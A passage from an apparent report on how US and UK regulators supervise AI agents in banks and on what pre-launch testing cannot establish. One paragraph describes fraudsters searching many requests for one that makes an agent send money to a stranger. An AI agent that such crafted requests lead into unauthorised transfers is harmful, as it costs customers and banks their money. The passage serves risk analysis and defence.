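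Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) describes four risk tiers that examiners can use, based on factors such as autonomy, financial impact and whether an action is reversible. The framework creates no new requirements, and banks don't have to use it to assess themselves, but it gives them a good idea of what examiners may ask. Earlier, in October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that US regulators were asking banks how they limit, monitor and shut down agents.

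FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes an FDIC request for comments on how examiners can tell controlled experiments with new technology from unsafe adoption. A record of staged release, with the limits at each stage and the reasons for raising them, would help a bank show that its experiment is controlled.

The main UK guidance is the PRA's Supervisory Statement 1/23 (SS1/23), which sets out what it expects from banks' model risk management. Firms already apply it to AI. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several firms called SS1/23 pragmatic and that most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Several also thought their traditional validation method would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread, because it depends on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. Some suggested more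 emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. These firms have an interest in flexible rules, but their point about validation agrees with the OCC's.

The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October 2026 without adding any rules. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, and that some had deployed tools before deciding who was responsible for them. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* adds that the FCA expects firms to stress-test their systems and keep fallback options. Firms can also try out systems through the FCA's testing schemes, which the roundtable participants considered sufficient.

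### What testing cannot settle

The 3/n rule assumes that future cases resemble the test cases. Markets can change in ways that have no precedent, and a system that handled the crashes of 2020 and 2022 may still fail in the next one. A firm can test the system under harsher, invented conditions, such as a day on which prices fall by 30% and nobody will buy, but it can't know how likely those conditions are. These tests are most useful for checking whether the limits still work when the model's forecasts are wrong.

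Fraudsters break the assumption in another way, because they search for the cases that fail. Suppose one request in 10,000 causes an agent to send money to a stranger. Someone who tries 10,000 different requests has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it. Hiring people to attack the system before launch will reveal some weaknesses. But if they find none, the 3/n rule doesn't bound the risk, because a real attacker may try something they did not.

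A firm's tests also can't show what happens when many firms' agents act alike. In Wang's backtests, all five models that traded more than a few times tended to buy the stocks with the most positive news, although the models came from several companies. The backtests limited each order to 1% of a stock's normal daily volume so that one agent wouldn't move the price much. If 50 firms each placed an order of that size for the same stock on the same day, they would be trying to buy half its normal volume, and the price in the test would be far too low.

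Under the US guidance, each bank should consider how shared data and assumptions could make several of its models fail together, and the FCA expects firms to understand their reliance on a single model. But a bank can't inspect its competitors' agents. At a Senate hearing reported by FedScoop, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that customers' agents could start a bank run by searching for risk. Each of those agents might pass all of its developer's tests, since moving savings out of a doubtful bank is sensible for an individual customer.
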